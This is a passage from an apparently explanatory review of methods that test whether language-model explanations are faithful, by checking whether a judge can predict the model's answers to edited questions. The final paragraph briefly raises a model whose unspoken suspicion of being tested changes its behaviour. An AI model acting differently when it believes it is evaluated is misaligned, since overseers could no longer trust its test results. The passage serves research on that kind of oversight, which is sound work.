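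*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) takes the gap between planted cues and ordinary questions as a sign that results with planted cues may be too optimistic. It studies unexpected behaviour that occurs without a planted cue. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b".

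A judge reads the original exchange and predicts whether such an edit will change the behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve these predictions. Training a model to predict how edits affect its own behaviour did improve them, including on new kinds of prompts.

When models were trained to write open-ended explanations, their explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

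### Where a changed question falls short

The test is limited by the quality of its changed questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* discusses a model that calls a hummingbird heavier than a pea after comparing their weights. If the changed question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the judge has to guess what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, because the explanation never mentioned one. If the change is too small, it may not test how the model combines several considerations.

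The judge may also get the answer right without the explanation, as ConSim's simulators did. Hase and Potts reduce this problem in their ordinary changed questions by keeping only those where the model and the simulator disagree about the correct answer. The simulator then can't predict the model's answer by giving its own, so the explanation can improve its prediction.

A good explanation may settle few other questions. When language models wrote changed questions for StrategyQA explanations, the explanations implied answers to only 53 to 59% of them, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues had to discard the rest. RORA can score a rationale that fits only one question. It can also score the human-written facts in StrategyQA, for which there is no model to ask a second question.

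Accurate prediction also does not necessarily mean an explanation is faithful, because a judge can predict a model's behaviour from an explanation that describes its habits correctly but not the process behind them. Karvonen and colleagues found that a second model, trained on the same data about the first, predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, models' own explanations were more useful than those of stronger outside models, which suggests some self-knowledge. The two studies test different abilities, so both results may be right.

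Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone who can run the model could ask it the changed question directly. They regard the test as a stand-in for cases that nobody can check this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. It is unknown how well success on checkable questions carries over to those cases.
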